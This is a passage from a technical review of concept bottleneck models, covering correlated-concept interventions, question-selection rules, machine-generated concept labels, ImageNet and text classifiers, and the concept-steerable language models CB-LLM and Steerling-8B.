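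The stochastic model's difficulty is the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives these figures for the concept layer with 900 concepts, where a correction step enters ten concepts for each of 512 images:

| Model | Parameters | Training step | Correction step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 231,000 | 6 ms | 2 ms |
| Stochastic | 104 million | 68 ms | 1,189 ms |
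| Latent-class, 10 hidden classes | 243,000 | 11 ms | 3 ms |

The latent-class figures are for ten hidden classes, but the bird model used 200, and the computation needed for the answer loss grows in proportion to the number of classes. Even the stochastic model's delay is tolerable for someone correcting one photograph at a time, but its memory use is a bigger problem when the concept list is long.

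### When the training correlations do not hold

All three methods assume that concepts are correlated in use as they were in training. Suppose a model trained mostly on all-black and all-pale birds receives a photograph of a gull with black wings and a white body. The encoder gives "dark plumage" a logit of −1, or a probability of 0.27, so the model correctly predicts that the plumage is not dark. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, marking the wing as black raises the mean of this logit by 1.6 to 0.6, and the model now wrongly predicts dark plumage. An ordinary hard model would have kept the correct value.

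Voted labels increase this risk because they leave out how unusual birds differ from the rest of their class. If a person marks a black tern's underparts as white to match the photograph, the update might also change concepts that the model had right. Shin and colleagues found that, even in ordinary models, corrections became less effective as concepts varied more within each class of their synthetic data.

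Updating the other concepts after a correction can lower accuracy even when the data hasn't changed. On CIFAR-10, the stochastic model's accuracy fell from about 71% to 67.4% after five corrections in random order. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the drop to the fixed shift applied to the corrected logit, which can be too large when a concept is very uncertain.

The models in the comparisons above were trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the results don't show how much accuracy would fall if the correlations between concepts changed. A builder can check this by correcting some concepts on labelled examples from the setting where people will use the model, then measuring whether the uncorrected concepts become less accurate. If they do, the builder should switch the updates off. An interface could also show which other values a correction has changed, so the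 user can reverse them.

### Why dependence does not stop leakage

Modelling the dependence between concepts can reduce interconcept leakage, because the encoder has less need to store information about the joint space in the value for "bone spur" when a covariance can represent how the two are related.

Modelling correlations between concepts doesn't help when the answer depends on something without a label. In the biopsy example, the correlation between cell shape and tumour type can't show whether the cancer has spread. If the head received a stochastic model's logits, joint training would still reward the encoder for encoding signs of metastases in them. Vandenhirtz and colleagues guard against this by giving the head binary values instead.

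Correlations that vary between images can create a new route for leakage. Suppose two concepts always have a probability of 0.5, but their sampled values always match when the answer is 1 and differ when it is 0. A flexible head can infer the answer from the samples, even though the probabilities shown to the user never change. The concept loss discourages this if the true labels follow a different pattern, but joint training can still produce it if the improvement in the answers outweighs the increase in concept loss.

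In the shuffled-label test from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the latent-class model scored 1% on CIFAR-100, the same as guessing. A stochastic model with one covariance matrix for all images scored 5%, so it leaked a little despite its binary values.

### Choosing what to ask

A builder can also get more from each correction by choosing the concepts well, which requires no change to the model. Shin and colleagues compared several rules, including these four:

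| Rule | Concept to correct next | Runs of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The one with a probability closest to 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution | The one whose value currently affects the answer scores most | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose true value should change the answer's probabilities most | 2k + 2 |
| Expected certainty | The one whose true value should reduce the answer's entropy most | 2k + 2 |

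The last two rules try both values of each concept and weight the results by their predicted probabilities. With 112 concepts, that takes 226 runs of the head, which is usually far cheaper than an expert's time. These rules can avoid questions whose answers are unlikely to change the prediction. For example, if a narrowed joint space has a probability of 0.99, the OR rule almost always leads to a referral, so there is little reason to ask about a spur even if its probability is 0.5.

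No selection rule was best on every dataset. Uncertainty did very well on CUB, while expected change led on the skin images. Expected certainty did worse than random choice on CUB when the head had learned from predicted concepts. With the stochastic model, expected certainty gave 78.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after five corrections and uncertainty gave 71.4%, but on CUB uncertainty led by 87.9% to 84.4%. A builder should therefore compare the rules on validation data. Shin and colleagues also found that dividing a total number of corrections across a batch of images, with more for difficult images, works better than giving each image the same number.

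Some questions cost more than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored each concept as

α × uncertainty + β × effect on the answer − γ × cost,

and tuned the three weights on validation data. For chest X-rays, they set costs of 1, 3 and 10 according to how difficult each concept was to label, since anyone can spot some findings while others need a radiologist. Their method did better than asking in a fixed order on chest X-rays, knee X-rays and birds. The size of the gain is unclear: the abstract reports 5–10% over competitive methods after five questions, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order.

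Their printed formula can underestimate a concept's effect on the answer because it averages the answer's probability over the concept's possible values before taking the absolute difference from the current probability. If "present" would raise the probability by 0.5 and "absent" would lower it by 0.5, and both are equally likely, the formula gives an effect of 0 even though the concept decides the answer. Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging avoids this.

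For one bird, the method chose questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the folded wings. A simulated expert can answer from the dataset's labels, but a person looking at the same photograph may not be able to see these features either. The questions make sense for a birdwatcher who saw the bird itself.

Another option is a memory that stores people's corrections and reuses them in suitable new cases, as described in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023).

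### Allowing for a mistaken expert

The latent-class model can account for wrong answers if the builder knows roughly how common they are. For an error rate ε, it replaces the probability p of a black wing in each hidden class with the probability that a person would report one, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). If 20% of answers are wrong, the values 0.9 and 0.1 in the earlier table become 0.74 and 0.26. Marking the wing as black then raises the probability of dark plumage to 0.729 instead of 0.865.

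On CUB with 20% of the answers flipped at random, this increased the latent-class model's average accuracy from 82.3% to 93.7%. The stochastic model reached at most 84.0%. The gain depends on other answers contradicting the wrong ones, which works especially well when there are only 200 possible lists. Real experts tend to make mistakes on the same difficult features, which random flips don't reproduce.

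In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train the model to decide when to ask a person. Each concept predictor has an extra output for asking, and so does the head. In the ideal version of their objective, the loss is 1 if the model answers wrongly. If it asks, the loss is a fixed amount, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

Suppose each query to an expert has a penalty of 0.1, each wrong label has a penalty of 1, and the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a wing. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, the expected penalty for querying is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. This is lower than the model's 0.2, so the model should query the expert. If the expert is wrong 15% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.25, and the model should use its own prediction. Training the model to distinguish these cases requires examples of the expert's answers as well as the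 true labels.

These penalties can't train a network directly, because small changes in its weights usually don't change which output it picks. Pugnana and colleagues therefore use a smooth loss. For each concept, it always rewards a high probability for the true value, and rewards a high probability for "ask" only when the expert was right. A further adjustment accounts for the penalty for asking.

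Experiments on CUB simulated fallible answers about concepts using the crowdworkers' recorded uncertainty, but assumed a perfect expert for the species. Letting the model query concepts gave no advantage over letting it query only the species. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model queried five of the 112 concepts, including features hidden by grass or the bird's pose. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but the model still predicted the right species.

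Asking for the final answer helps most when labels are missing. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 concepts that can't distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking, the system was 98.4% accurate, and the model itself answered for about 82% of the images. With a penalty of 0.5 per request, accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the 87.8% of an end-to-end model that could also ask for help.

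The method treats concepts as independent, so an expert's answer about the wing doesn't change the prediction for "dark plumage". It also assumes that judging a wing takes as much effort as naming the species, although the wing is usually easier.

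## Classifying ImageNet with concepts labelled by other models

Every method described so far needs people to label at least some of the concepts. Most image collections have no such labels, and adding them soon gets expensive. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has more than a million training images, so covering 100 concepts per image would take over 100 million labels.

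*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presented the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, using other models to supply the concept labels. "Label-free" is slightly misleading, because the model does learn from concept labels, though they come from CLIP instead of people.

### From class names to a sparse head

The builder provides the images, the class names and a finished image network, in this case a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The remaining steps run automatically:

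1. The language model GPT-3 lists concepts for each class. The prompts ask for features that help to recognise the class, things that often appear around it, and broader categories it belongs to.
2. Four filters shorten the list. They remove names longer than 30 characters, names too similar to a class name, near-duplicates, and concepts that get low CLIP scores even on their five best-matching training images.
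3. CLIP scores every remaining concept against every training image.
4. A linear concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the network's features. A fifth filter then drops any concept whose learned values match CLIP's scores poorly on validation images.
5. A sparse linear head learns to predict the class, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Step 4 compares patterns across images. Let q hold one concept's learned values for all the training images and P hold CLIP's scores for it, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

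similarity = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean has a cubed value of 27, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above it, so the clearest examples of a concept count most.

The fourth filter keeps concepts that CLIP can recognise, which may not be the ones the task needs. If CLIP can't detect a narrowed joint space, the filter may remove that concept without warning the builder. The prompt about a class's surroundings adds background concepts to the list. A model that recognises boats partly by "water" has a readable reason for its answer, but it may fail on a boat in a car park.

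The ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts and classified 71.95% of the test images correctly. The original network reached 76.13%, or 74.35% with a sparse head on its unnamed features. Sparsity lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points, and using concepts lowered it by another 2.4. Training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. The result is mainly of historical interest because it showed that these models could handle a large dataset without human concept labels.

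*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the method to chest X-rays, using GPT-4o to propose concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to score them. To get yes-or-no labels, it splits each concept's scores into two clusters. The clustering produces a "present" and an "absent" group even for a concept that no X-ray shows, so someone should check examples from both.

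### Concepts from other images and detected regions

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced a method that finds a direction in a trained network for each concept, using either a separate set of labelled images or a description of the concept in words. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the second option works only if the trained network is CLIP's own image encoder. A label-free concept layer works with any image network. On CIFAR-100, the label-free model reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for a post-hoc model with concepts from text.

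Concept directions learned from borrowed images can be wrong if those images look different from the images in the task. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using synthetic pictures of objects whose shape, colour and texture they knew. They trained concept detectors on abstract patterns, such as plain stripes, and applied them to the objects. The detectors were 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% on the objects.

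This was not visible in the final answers, because a head trained on the detectors' outputs classified every object correctly. When the team replaced it with an "oracle" head that applies the correct rule from true concepts to the 36 classes, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained head had learned to use the outputs whether or not they matched the concepts they were named after.

Builders can check for a mismatch without any concept labels for their own images. They train a simple classifier on the network's features to tell the borrowed images from their own. If ε is the classifier's error rate, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In the synthetic experiments, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' errors. A classifier may separate almost any two collections of real photographs,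 so the distance is more useful for comparing possible sources than for deciding whether one source is close enough.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) labels the task's own images with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as present if the detector draws at least one box for it with enough confidence. The method drops concepts that never get a box, which helps to remove non-visual ones such as "loud music", an entry in a label-free concept list. The encoder also trains on crops of individual boxes, so that it learns to recognise a concept without its surroundings.

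Even with the boxes, concept labels can be wrong, because the detector receives only the concepts that the language model listed for each image's class. If "hooked bill" is listed for hawks but not for parrots, every photograph of a parrot is labelled "absent" for that concept, even when the hooked bill is clearly visible. As with CUB's voted labels, an encoder can score well by recognising the class. Running the detector for every concept on every image would avoid this but take much more computing.

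### How well random concepts do

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how well a concept layer filled with random numbers can do. Suppose an image network produces d features z, and a linear classifier on those features computes a score w·z + b. With k random concepts, the best linear head can reproduce this score with an average squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

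where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. This is the linearity problem again. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a dense head on 4,505 random concepts could copy any linear classifier on them exactly. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that label-free, post-hoc and VLG models did only slightly better than the same number of random concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy is to limit the number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of nonzero weights per class. These are the accuracies with a limit of five:

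| Dataset | Image network | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows of the table, random concepts do worse than chosen ones when the number of concepts per class is limited. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM with five concepts per class also does better than the original label-free model did with about 30.

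In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free ones by 15 points, and VLG-CBM is only seven points ahead of random. The ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a few random mixtures of its features are informative. A limit of five is therefore not enough to show that concepts are meaningful, and builders should run the random baseline on their own image network.

The limit also means that a short explanation can be complete. Interfaces often show only the five concepts that contribute most to an answer. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's answers changed, compared with 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. The small change is expected, since VLG-CBM was trained with an average of five weights per class.

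### Machine labels against expert labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the labels themselves. They ran three models on datasets that already had reference labels, using the same list of concepts. Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that it finds. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts:

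| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Shapes3d contains computer-drawn scenes of coloured objects. Its concepts are the easiest of the three datasets for a person, but all three models label them badly. Debole and colleagues suggest this is because the pictures look too different from the photographs the models learned from. So a builder can't judge whether a model will label a concept well by how easy the concept is for a person.

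Grounding DINO's scores on CUB look surprisingly good for attributes such as bill shape. If Debole and colleagues kept the VLG-CBM procedure, the detector only had to confirm attributes already listed for each species, which would make high precision almost automatic. The three labelling models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones were left out because of the computation they required. The table is a reason to measure label quality, but it doesn't show how well a current multimodal model would label the images.

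The effect of label errors depends on their kind as well as their number. Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, and the trained encoder still predicted 98% of the concepts correctly. With these random flips, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. An encoder that learns these averages still classifies concepts correctly at a threshold of 0.5, although its probabilities are too close to 0.5.

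Systematic errors don't average out. If a model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the encoder learns that water is a boat, and more images only reinforce the mistake. On the synthetic objects, machine labels gave these results:

| Source of the labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
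| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO has the best concept accuracy of the three models but by far the worst result with the oracle head. It rarely detected these concepts, yet its accuracy was high because each object has only a few of the possible shapes, colours and textures, so "absent" is usually the right answer. Precision and recall are therefore better checks than accuracy for rare concepts.

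Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features, because uncorrelated errors do no harm. But Grounding DINO ranks first by this measure, even though it did worst with the oracle head. The differences are also small, with an average correlation of 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3.

### Adding 340 human-labelled images

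A few human labels can repair much of the damage. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, keep a large model's image encoder but replace its concept labels. The encoder turns every image into a vector, and experts label the concepts in a small number of images. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar examples, then extends their labels to the other images. For two images whose vectors are a distance r apart, the similarity is proportional to

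exp(−r² / 2ρ²),

where the method learns the length ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ the factor is 0.61, and at 3ρ it is only 0.01, so an expert's label mostly affects images that the encoder places nearby. If no labelled image is close, the prediction is uncertain. The method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts to ask the experts about next.

The team compared it with other models after experts had labelled 340 images. The scores are F1 scores for the concepts. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect predictions. The hybrid model here uses CLIP's image encoder.

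| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Label-free | VLG-CBM | Ordinary model, 340 images | Hybrid, 340 images | Ordinary model, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On CelebA, the label-free model had a higher F1 for the final answer (0.99) than the ordinary model trained on every label (0.96), even though the label-free model's concepts were much worse.

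Expert labels helped most clearly on skin lesions, where the seven concepts are types of lesion. VLG-CBM recognised them no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, while the hybrid reached 0.88. CLIP's encoder had grouped similar lesions together to some extent, even though CLIP could not reliably match them to their names.

The hybrid's probabilities are also more trustworthy. Its calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with at least 0.14 for every other model in the comparison.

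Labelling 340 images can still be a lot of work, because 112 attributes per bird adds up to 38,080 answers. Builders can first try a linear classifier trained on a small labelled sample, which is simpler and may be enough. With features from DINOv3 instead of CLIP, this classifier matched or beat the hybrid on CelebA and the skin lesions.

### Discovering concepts first and naming them last

A list written in advance can also contain the wrong concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that such concepts may be impossible to learn from the data or too weak to predict the answer. They instead take concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned collection. A multimodal language model then names the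 patterns and labels a selection of images. The researchers also count how many concepts contribute to each individual decision, because an average per class can hide decisions that use many concepts.

AnyBottle, which Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe in *ANYBOTTLE*, goes further and leaves naming until the end. It needs no concept labels, but it does need a "teacher", an ordinary neural classifier trained on the same image features. It works as follows:

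1. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of unnamed patterns from the features.
2. The method fits the patterns selected so far to the teacher's outputs and calculates what remains unexplained, called the residual.
3. On the images with the largest residuals, it finds regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck model. Patterns active in those regions form a shortlist.
4. It adds the pattern on the shortlist that best explains the residual, then returns to step 2. It stops when the model is close enough to the teacher or new patterns no longer help.
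5. It trains the final head on shortened lists of random length, always starting with the first pattern selected. The head can therefore answer an easy image from a few patterns and use more for a hard one.
6. An automated system proposes names for the selected patterns, and a person checks them.

In step 4, a pattern's score for one class is |c · R| / ‖c‖, where c is the vector of its activations and R is the vector of residuals. Suppose the residuals for three images are 2, −1 and −1. A pattern active only in the first image scores 2, while one equally active in all three images scores 0 because its activations don't distinguish the first image from the others.

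AnyBottle matched its teacher's accuracy on most of the six image datasets it was tested on and was within two points on the rest. The datasets included subsets of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes, but not the full 1,000. On five of the six, AnyBottle used between a sixtieth and a sixteenth as many concepts as a linear classifier on the whole pool. It used two concepts to pass 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear. It also sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 concepts, as accurately as a classifier using 31,477.

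When the team chose patterns at random from the pool, the model needed 231 patterns on average instead of 145, but it still came within 2.1 points of the teacher. Careful selection mainly shortens the list and yields patterns whose strongest examples look more alike.

Stammer and colleagues warn that their method selects concepts for reproducing the teacher's answers, whether or not those answers are well founded. Suppose doctors usually place a ruler beside a suspicious mole before photographing it, and the teacher has learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. AnyBottle would then select a "ruler" pattern because it helps reproduce the teacher's answers. Test accuracy would not reveal the problem if the test photographs had rulers too.

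A short list makes such a shortcut easier to find, provided that the names are right. If the same pattern responds to both rulers and dark edges, and the system labels it "dark edge", a doctor reading the list would see nothing wrong. The team says that checking a few dozen names is practical. But the list is longest for skin lesions, a medical task where a mistake matters most. There, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

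### What a person should check

Machine labels can replace human ones for training when a human-labelled sample shows that their errors are few or close to random. The test set still needs human labels, because an encoder that has learned to mark water as a boat would score perfectly against machine labels with the same error.

The sample should come from the setting where people will use the model, and the people labelling it should not see the machine's labels or the class. A few hundred random images are a reasonable start, but they contain too few examples of rare concepts. A concept present in 5% of images appears in only about 17 of 340. For such concepts, drawing separate samples from the images the machine marked "present" and "absent" is better.

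Suppose the machine finds a striped breast in 500 of 10,000 photographs. A person checks 50 of these and agrees with 45, so precision is about 90% and roughly 450 of the 500 are right. The person also checks 50 of the 9,500 photographs marked "absent" and finds one striped breast. That suggests 190 missed birds, so recall is only 450 / (450 + 190), or about 70%. Because this estimate rests on a single bird, the "absent" sample needs to be several times larger. (The numbers are invented.)

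The builder should then sort the errors by class, background and the other concepts present, since a pattern such as "always wrong near water" does more damage than the same number of scattered mistakes. If the builder knows the correct rule from concepts to answers, or has enough human labels to learn it, they can use the oracle-head test to check whether the encoder's outputs work as the concepts they are named after. For patterns discovered without names, a person should look at images with strong, weak and no activation, because the strongest examples alone can make a wrong name look right.

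Concepts that fail these checks need human labels on some images, which a linear classifier or a Gaussian process can extend to the rest. Human labels matter most if people will correct the model. *Measuring What Matters* found that corrections sometimes lowered accuracy when the concept list came from an automated process. If experts can't label a concept either, the builder should remove it, even if task accuracy falls.

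## Language models with a concept layer

Text needs as many concept labels as images do. DBpedia, a standard collection of short encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts, so checking each one for 476 concepts would take more than 266 million labels. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoided this labelling by using a small model to compare each text with the concept names. They built two kinds of CB-LLM, one that classifies text and one that writes it.

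### Classifying reviews and news

The classifier is a concept bottleneck model built on a pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa. RoBERTa turns a text into a vector, a concept layer turns the vector into one score per concept, and a sparse linear head picks the class. Training has five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews and "generous portion sizes" for positive ones.
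2. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts every concept and every text into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text.
3. A correction step changes a score to 0 if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a different class from the text's own.
4. RoBERTa and the concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores, using the same cubed similarity as the Label-free CBM.
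5. The head learns to predict the class from the concept layer's output, with negative values replaced by 0.

Scoring all 560,000 Yelp reviews took 1.6 hours. The language model Llama 3 8B needed about 8 hours to label just 1,000.

The correction step uses the right answer to edit the concept labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a positive review praises the lobster but complains about the price, and the scores are 0.5 for "amazing flavors" and 0.4 for "overpriced". The correction step changes the 0.4 to 0, even though "overpriced" was a correct label.

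After the correction, every score above 0 belongs to a concept from the text's own class. A head that receives these labels can almost always predict the class, so the builder learns very little by testing whether the labels are sufficient. The concept layer can also predict these labels well by recognising the class first, as with CUB's voted labels.

| Test accuracy | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
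|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concept model with Llama 3 labels for 1,000 texts | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| End-to-end RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the classifier matches the end-to-end model, but some of the gain may come from class information in the labels. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected model significantly outperforms the model with Llama 3 labels, but with RoBERTa it does so only on AG News.

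The team also asked crowdworkers how well each concept's name matched the five texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, and the comparison model averaged 2.75. When workers compared explanations of single predictions, they preferred CB-LLM's 50% of the time and the other model's 29%. The evidence is weak because it covers only five concepts and five texts per dataset. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently. In the main text, the baseline is the model with Llama 3 labels, but in an appendix it is randomly chosen texts and explanations, which would be much easier to beat.

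Users can remove a concept they consider unfair. When the team removed "overpriced", 2,726 Yelp predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about high prices. In some of the others, the concept's unit may have responded to general dissatisfaction. The correction step makes this more likely because it erases "overpriced" from positive reviews.

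CB-LLM is still a baseline for newer designs. *Gated Concept Adapters* (November 2026) builds concept bottlenecks into the layers of a language model instead of adding one near the output, and compares its results with CB-LLM's on AG News.

### Keeping concepts out of the unlabelled units

A generator predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An article's topic isn't enough to determine the next token, so Sun and colleagues put a layer of unlabelled units beside the concept layer. Llama 3 8B feeds both layers, and a linear head uses both to score every token in the vocabulary. The concepts in the main experiments are the datasets' classes, such as world, sport, business and technology for AG News.

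The unlabelled units are a side channel, so the head may learn to ignore the concepts. To discourage this, the team trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while training the units to make those predictions uninformative. With four topics, this fully succeeds when the classifier gives each topic a probability of 25%. The team discards the classifier after training.

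To steer the generator, the team sets one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, then generates 100 tokens without a prompt. They use another classifier to check whether the text belongs to the chosen class. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the class at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
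| Steering success without the added classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steering success with it | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity of CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Steering improves greatly when the units can't easily duplicate the concepts. On Yelp, the CB-LLM's perplexity is almost twice as high, though Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar because text that lacks fluency can reach about 500.

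A linear classifier can miss information. For example, if exactly one of two units is active in sports articles, and both or neither are active in other articles, it can't detect the topic from those units. Also, only some of the topic information can be removed from the units. To write a sports article, the model needs the names of teams and players, which a single "sport" value can't supply, so the units have to keep details that hint at the topic.

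The team also built a chatbot with four concept units, two for recognising harmless and harmful requests and two for producing harmless and toxic replies. It recognised toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy and followed steering 91% of the time. Someone with access to the concept layer could also use the steering to switch toxic replies on.

### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, uses far more concepts. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, according to the company's launch post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026). Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about first.

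Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describe the concept module. It sits between the main network and the head that scores tokens, and splits the network's output, a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state h, into three parts:

h = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The model has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 discovered ones. Each concept has a learned vector that is the same for every text, and the model multiplies this vector by the concept's predicted probability. The residual is what remains of h. The final model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

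To create the labels, the team had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped about 14 million distinct tags into concepts. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labelled the training data. In a small study, people rated the concepts' names 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted lists of associated words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The study did not test the labels on the passages. A language model judged those instead, rating their relevance 2.94 out of 5 on average.

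A label covers a whole passage, so the training loss uses a soft version of OR to combine a concept's probabilities at the passage's tokens. The combined probability is high if the probability at any one token is high. For example, if "personal banking" has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at a passage's three tokens, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928.

The discovered concepts learn to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labelled concepts. Another loss penalises linear correlation between the labelled and discovered parts. People or software can name the discovered concepts only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters.

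Early in training, the head receives the correct labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones. The team gradually phases out the correct concepts before release. In a trial with a smaller model, removing them too early produced concept vectors that matched their names poorly, rated about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

### Changing "personal banking"

Suppose the model has to complete "We stopped at the bank to …" and is choosing between "withdraw" and "fish". A concept's contribution to a word's score is its probability times the dot product of its vector and the word's weights in the head. For "personal banking", let the dot products be 2 for "withdraw" and −0.5 for "fish", and let its probability be 0.9. (All the numbers are invented, and this is the only active labelled concept.)

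| Contribution | "withdraw" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|
| "Personal banking" | 1.80 | −0.45 |
| Discovered concepts | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Residual | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total score | 2.60 | 0.70 |

With only these two words to choose from, the probability of "withdraw" is 1/(1 + e^(−1.9)), or about 87%. Setting "personal banking" to 0 changes the scores to 0.80 for "withdraw" and 1.15 for "fish". The probability of "withdraw" falls to 41%, making "fish" the more likely word.

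The residual must keep its old value during this change. If the program recalculated it as h minus the two concept parts, the residual would include the vector the user had just removed, and neither score would change.

Removing the concept also raised the score for "fish", because the concept's contribution to that score had been negative. Madsen and colleagues saw the same side effect when they suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing, which made unrelated words such as "problem" more likely. They now subtract only positive contributions. In the example, that leaves "fish" at 0.70 and gives "withdraw" a probability of 52%.

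Steering in Steerling-8B also adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers, or subtracts it to suppress the concept. Later layers can react to the change, so the sum in the table no longer predicts the exact result.

The team tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read, and the team took the harmonic mean of the average scores. After the main training run, steering scored 1.02, while naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse writing. For about a third of the concepts, steering had no effect at any strength, so the team added training in which it injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for responding to them. Steering then scored 1.15. The language model that scored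 the texts had also tagged the passages and named the concepts, so its scores may be biased towards its own interpretation of each concept.

### What the 89% share includes

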